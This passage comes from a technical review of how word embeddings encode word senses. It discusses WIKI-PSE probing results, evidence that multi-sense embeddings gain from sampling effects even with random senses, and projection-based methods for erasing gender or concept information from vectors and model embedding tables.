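Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues report one score per setting and don't report how scores vary between seeds. Their ranking of the three kinds of vector is still convincing because it held in all 24 comparisons. Smaller differences are less certain. For example, the neural probe scored 0.797 on 300-dimensional structured skip-gram vectors and 0.790 on 400-dimensional ones, a drop that could be due to chance in training.

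### Checks for each confound

Some of these confounds can push a score in either direction, depending on the data:

| Confound | Direction of the error | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative words differ in frequency | False success | Match the two groups on frequency, or train a probe on frequency alone |
| Lexical memorization in probes that receive pairs | False success | Use separate vocabularies for training, tuning and testing, and test on mismatched pairs |
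| Category shortcut | False success | Use negative examples from the same category as the positive ones |
| Variants of a word in both training and test sets | False success | Keep all variants on the same side of the split |
| A probe flexible enough to memorize its training words | False success | Test on held-out words and compare with a control task |
| Negative examples from too narrow a range | False success | Add random words from the whole vocabulary to the test set |
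| Missing labels | False failure | Have people judge a sample of the probe's false positives |
| Wrong labels | Usually false failure | Have people judge a sample of the probe's misses, and drop labels that rest on very few mentions |
| Ambiguous words used as negative examples | False failure | Remove or relabel them, then retrain the probe |
| Few positive examples | Usually false failure | Plot the score against the number of examples, and try an easier class of the same size |
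| Unsuitable regularization | Either | Try several penalty strengths on separate tuning words, with vectors on the same scale |
| Sense rare or absent in the training corpus | Low score wrongly blamed on the embedding method | Count how often the sense occurs in that corpus |
| Classes too broad to separate senses | Either | Relabel a sample with finer classes |
| Window, dimension, corpus or random seed | Either | Retrain the embedding with other settings and several seeds, and report the spread |

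## Whether the encoded senses matter in use

If a probe trained on labelled food words classifies "apple" as food, the vector contains a detectable trace of the fruit sense. A system that uses the same vector for another task, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, learns its own weights and may never use that trace. Even if it does, the trace may make no difference, because the words around "apple" usually make the meaning clear. Researchers can test whether the encoded senses matter by giving a system vectors in which rare senses have more or less weight and comparing the results, or by removing information from the vectors and measuring how much the system's performance drops.

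### The WIKI-PSE vectors in practical tasks

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues compared their three kinds of vector on five tasks. The main one was entity typing, in which a system reads a sentence and predicts the type of a name in it. The other four were judging whether film reviews and product reviews are positive, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, and recognising paraphrases. For these four, they represented each sentence by the average of its word vectors. Ordinary text has no @ signs, so they used the average of the vectors for "apple" and "@apple@". Four of the five sets of scores were:

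| Vector | Entity typing | Film reviews | Subjectivity | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 65.4 | 72.0 | 89.4 | 71.5 |
| Word vector | 64.6 | 71.4 | 89.2 | 71.3 |
| Uniform sum | 61.6 | 68.8 | 87.9 | 71.3 |
| GloVe | 58.1 | 75.2 | 91.3 | 72.5 |
| fastText | 55.5 | 75.2 | 91.2 | 71.6 |

This order of the three kinds of vector is the reverse of their order in probing. The weighted sum also beat the uniform sum on product reviews, by 72.3 to 69.1. The word "Friday" illustrates why. WIKI-PSE gives it the class location as well as time, because there is a Friday Mountain. In a sentence about an announcement made on a Friday, the system with uniform sums predicted a location. The system with weighted sums, which give the mountain almost no weight, correctly predicted a time.

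The researchers conclude that these tasks seldom depend on rare senses. Probing also gives the mountain sense of "Friday" as much weight as the day, while a typing task weights each sense by how often it appears. If "Friday" means the day in 98 of 100 mentions, a typing system that always answers "time" is right 98 times.

The weighted sum's lead over the word vector is at most 0.8 points, which could be chance. The uniform sum trails the word vector by more, but vector length may explain part of that gap. Adding several sense vectors at full weight tends to produce a longer vector, so ambiguous words count for more in a sentence average. Scaling all the vectors to the same length would show how much this matters. Training corpus size may also matter more on the sentence tasks than how embeddings weight senses. GloVe and fastText, which were trained on much larger corpora, scored above the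 word vectors on all the sentence tasks but below them in probing and entity typing.

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues call for harder tasks that depend on rare senses as well as frequent ones. They could already make a small task of this kind from the typing data by scoring the system separately on mentions that carry a word's minority sense. If the extra weight on rare senses is useful at all, the uniform sum should score highest on those mentions.

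### Separate vectors for each sense

Other researchers have tried to help systems by training a vector for each sense. *Do Multi-Sense Embeddings Improve Natural Language Understanding?* (Li and Jurafsky, 2015) uses a method that assigns each occurrence of a word to a sense already found or to a new one. The method is more likely to choose a sense if it fits the context and if many earlier occurrences have been assigned to it. To represent the word in a new sentence, it averages the word's sense vectors, weighted by how probable each sense is in that sentence.

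Li and Jurafsky also joined this average to the word's ordinary vector. That doubles the number of coordinates from 50 to 100, so they compared the result with an ordinary vector of 100 coordinates. In the table, the two relatedness rows give correlations with human ratings of how closely two sentences are related, and the others give accuracy:

| Task | One vector, 50 | Sense average, 50 | One vector, 100 | Word vector and sense average, 100 | One vector, 300 |
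|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.925 | 0.938 | 0.940 | 0.952 | 0.954 |
| Relation between two nouns | 0.748 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.778 | 0.798 |
| Relatedness, simple network | 0.824 | 0.836 | 0.835 | 0.845 | 0.850 |
| Relatedness, LSTM | 0.843 | 0.846 | 0.850 | 0.854 | 0.850 |
| Finding names | 0.852 | 0.854 | 0.867 | 0.871 | 0.882 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.768 | 0.763 | 0.774 |
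| Sentiment, Stanford Treebank | 0.818 | 0.820 | 0.838 | 0.838 | 0.854 |

With equal numbers of coordinates, sense vectors gave statistically significant gains only in the first three rows. Li and Jurafsky suggest that sentiment depends on words such as "good" and "bad", whose senses mostly have the same sentiment. Most words in the name-finding task are not names in any of their senses.

Making the single vector longer worked about as well. A single vector with 100 coordinates did at least as well as the 50-coordinate sense average on nearly every task, and one with 300 coordinates had the best score in every row except the LSTM one. No results are reported for sense vectors with 300 coordinates, so the experiment does not show whether separate senses would still help at that size.

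They suspect that the networks can pick out the relevant part of a mixed vector. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) has gates that control which information it keeps, and the advantage of sense vectors was no longer significant with the LSTM. If they are right, a system can use a mixed vector without anyone separating its senses first. The gain from longer vectors supports this idea less strongly, because the WIKI-PSE probes improved only slightly between 100 and 400 coordinates. Longer vectors may help these tasks by holding more of other kinds of information.

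### Random senses

Sense vectors had seemed to help more clearly on word-similarity tests. Li and Jurafsky's vectors raised the correlation with human ratings from 64.6 to 67.0 (out of 100) on SCWS, where people rate the similarity of two words that each appear in a sentence.

Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2018), in *Coming to Your Senses*, first checked whether correct senses help on such tests. They used OntoNotes, a corpus of 1.5 million words with hand-labelled senses, and trained skip-gram on part of it with and without the labels. On SCWS, single vectors scored 64.0 and sense vectors, averaged over each word's senses, scored 62.6. On WordSim-353, which presents word pairs without sentences, the scores were 44.7 and 41.3.

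Dividing a word's few occurrences in OntoNotes among its senses leaves little text for each vector, but the researchers found the same pattern with pseudowords in Wikipedia, where text is plentiful. Single vectors scored higher than separate sense vectors in all four Wikipedia comparisons, by between 0.2 and 9.1 points. Separating the senses correctly did not raise the scores, so these tests cannot show how well a method separates senses.

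To find out where the published gains came from, they assigned each occurrence of a word to a "sense" at random. With ordinary skip-gram, the random sense vectors scored 67.3 on SCWS, against 65.7 for single vectors. This is almost the same as a gain that Neelakantan and colleagues had published in 2014, from 65.5 to 67.2. On WordSim-353 there was no gain (69.8 against 70). Dubossarsky and colleagues then reran two published methods, Li and Jurafsky's and one by Mancini and colleagues from 2017, and shuffled the sense labels that each method had assigned. The table shows how far the sense vectors beat single vectors:

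| Method and test | Gain with the method's own senses | Gain with shuffled senses |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Jurafsky, SCWS | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| Li and Jurafsky, WordSim-353 | 6.8 | 7.7 |
| Mancini and colleagues, SCWS | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Mancini and colleagues, WordSim-353 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

Three of the four gains were about as large or larger with meaningless senses. Meaning may have contributed to the gain in the third row, although the single-vector scores also differed between the two runs (57.2 and 62.4).

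Dubossarsky and colleagues explain the gain as an effect of sampling. They treat a word's representation as a random quantity that varies with the sentences from which a program learns it. If $X$ and $Y$ are the representations of two words, then

$$E[X\cdot Y]=E[X]\cdot E[Y]+\mathrm{cov}(X,Y)$$

A similarity computed from two single vectors estimates only the first term on the right and misses the tendency of related words to vary together. Suppose each representation is a single number, and both words have the value 1 in the same half of the samples and 0 in the rest. The average product is 0.5, but the product of the averages is 0.25. Splitting a word's occurrences into senses, even random ones, gives several samples of its representation instead of one.

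This derivation does not quite fit how the tests score sense vectors. They average the similarity over every pair of vectors from the two words, which again gives the product of the two averages, 0.25 in the example. A simpler possible explanation is that averaging several separately trained vectors reduces random noise. Either way, the gain comes from the sampling, since shuffled senses carry no meaning.

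Later work can credit a benefit to meaning only if the benefit shrinks or disappears when the senses are random. This control is strict because it keeps the method and the number of senses and removes only their meaning. It also raises the possibility that the uniform sums in WIKI-PSE might owe some of their probing success to adding separately trained vectors. But the weighted sums add the same vectors and did worse in probing than ordinary word vectors, so adding vectors is not enough to raise a probe's score.

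### Projecting out what a probe uses

Comparing whole embeddings changes many things at once. A more direct test removes one kind of information and leaves the rest as nearly intact as possible. A linear probe scores a word by the dot product of its vector $x$ with a weight vector $w$, so subtracting the part of $x$ that lies along $w$ disables the probe:

$$x'=x-\frac{w\cdot x}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

Now $w\cdot x'=0$ for every word. In the earlier two-dimensional example, removing the food axis leaves "google" at (0, 4), "banana" at (0, 0.1) and "apple" at (0, 3.8). The food probe no longer works, but a new classifier could still pick out "banana" as the word with hardly any company contexts.

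Classifiers can still recover gender stereotypes from word vectors after attempts to remove them. One method, by Bolukbasi and colleagues in 2016, measured a word's gender association along the line from "she" to "he" and set it to zero for words that should be neutral. Another trained GloVe vectors that concentrate gender in one coordinate, which users can drop. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 5,000 words with the strongest gender associations before debiasing, trained a non-linear classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the rest. It recovered the original association for 88.88 percent of the test words with the first method and 96.53 percent with the second, compared with about 98 percent before debiasing. After debiasing, "nurse" is no closer to explicitly feminine words than to masculine ones, but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", and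 a classifier can learn from such groups.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the removal. They train a linear classifier, project out the directions it uses, train another on what is left, and continue until no linear classifier does better than guessing. On GloVe vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100 to 49.3 percent. Ten rounds of removing directions learned from data reduced it to 54.4 percent, while removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", reduced it only to 80.7 percent.

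A small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0 percent accuracy after all 35 rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this, because their method protects only against linear classifiers. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) still describes removal that also works against non-linear classifiers as largely an open problem. Its method looks for a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions match, not only their averages.

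Each projection can also damage other information. In the two-dimensional example, a second round would remove the vertical axis and the company sense of "apple" with it. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single well-chosen projection protects against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds, and changes fewer of the nearest neighbours of other words.

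### What a system loses

Removing information shows something about use only when a researcher then runs a system on the altered vectors. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They removed six grammatical and naming properties, one at a time, from the vectors in its last layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, its accuracy was about 94 percent:

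| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
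| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase more accurately than the grammatical relation, yet removing phrase boundaries did not hurt BERT's performance. The random control matters most in the first row, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors destroys nearly everything in them. The drop to 7.1 percent is therefore weak evidence about grammatical relations in particular. The comparison is much clearer for coarse parts of speech, where accuracy was 61.9 percent after removing them and 89.7 percent in the random control.

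Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the importance of a property, although six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well. In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When they hid the word, accuracy was about 57 percent before any removal. Removing phrase boundaries lowered it by about one point, slightly more than removing random directions did, so BERT may make some use of phrase boundaries when the word is hidden.

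A second control checks whether the projection removed too much. The researchers gave the system the correct label of the removed property and retrained its final step. For every property except grammatical relations, word prediction returned to roughly its original level or higher, which suggests that the missing property caused most of the damage. Retraining with the labels also improves prediction by three to four points when nothing has been removed, so the recovery is slightly overstated.

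### Removing one sense of a word

Researchers were removing single senses from word vectors long before probing. *Orthogonal Negation in Vector Spaces for Modelling Word-Meanings and Document Retrieval* (Widdows, 2003) did so to improve search. To look for "suit" without its legal meaning, a search engine subtracts the part along "lawsuit" from the vector of "suit". The documents found this way contained up to 76 percent fewer synonyms and neighbours of the unwanted word than those found by ordinary "NOT" searches. *Semantic Technology-Assisted Review* (2017) used the same subtraction on a collection of patents, in which "mantle" can refer to a laboratory heater or to a type of cell in cancer research. Subtracting the part along "burkitt", the name of a lymphoma, removed the medical words from the neighbours of "mantle", and subtracting the part along "stirrer" removed the laboratory ones.

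A word's vector can still encode a sense after its neighbours change, as the work on gender shows. The neighbouring word also only approximates the sense. If the cosine between "lawsuit" and the true legal sense vector of "suit" is 0.8, subtracting the "lawsuit" direction leaves $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$ of the length of the legal component, and a probe might still find it.

The closest recent work edits the input tables of language models. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, remove concepts such as Harry Potter from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They split the token vectors into shared directions, much as sparse coding does, and identify the directions that belong to the concept. They then subtract from each token's vector the part that those directions contribute. Editing only the table lowered Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the 18 concepts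 from 84.4 to 45.8 percent (guessing gives 25 percent). Adding random noise of matched size to the same tokens lowered it only to 76.9 percent, so the direction of the change mattered as well as its size. The edit also lowered accuracy on questions about similar topics, from 92.4 to 85.4 percent.

Some of Suslik and colleagues' examples look like the removal of a sense. After an edit that also changed later layers, Gemma could describe Prince Harry but could no longer identify Harry Potter. When they erased Valentine's Day from Llama in the same way, the model defined "romance" as a style in music instead of an emotion. But they tested knowledge of concepts, not word senses. The method also changes only the vectors of tokens that occur in sentences about the concept but not in a sample of ordinary sentences. An ambiguous word with another common meaning is likely to occur in both, in which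 case the method leaves its vector unchanged.

No published study seems to have removed a labelled sense from static vectors, confirmed with probes that it was gone, and then measured the effect on a task. Most research on erasure targets information other than word senses. The benchmarks in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), for example, test whether a method can hide gender or race.

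Researchers could run such a study with WIKI-PSE. They could estimate how much of the fruit's sense vector the vector of "@apple@" contains, subtract it, and do the same for other words with a food sense. Linear and neural food probes should then fail on held-out edited words, while organization probes should work as before. Finally, they would run the entity-typing system on sentences about the fruit and sentences about the company, using the original vectors, the edited vectors, and vectors altered by the same amount in random directions. If only the edited vectors lowered accuracy, and only on sentences about the fruit, the system must have been using the fruit sense.
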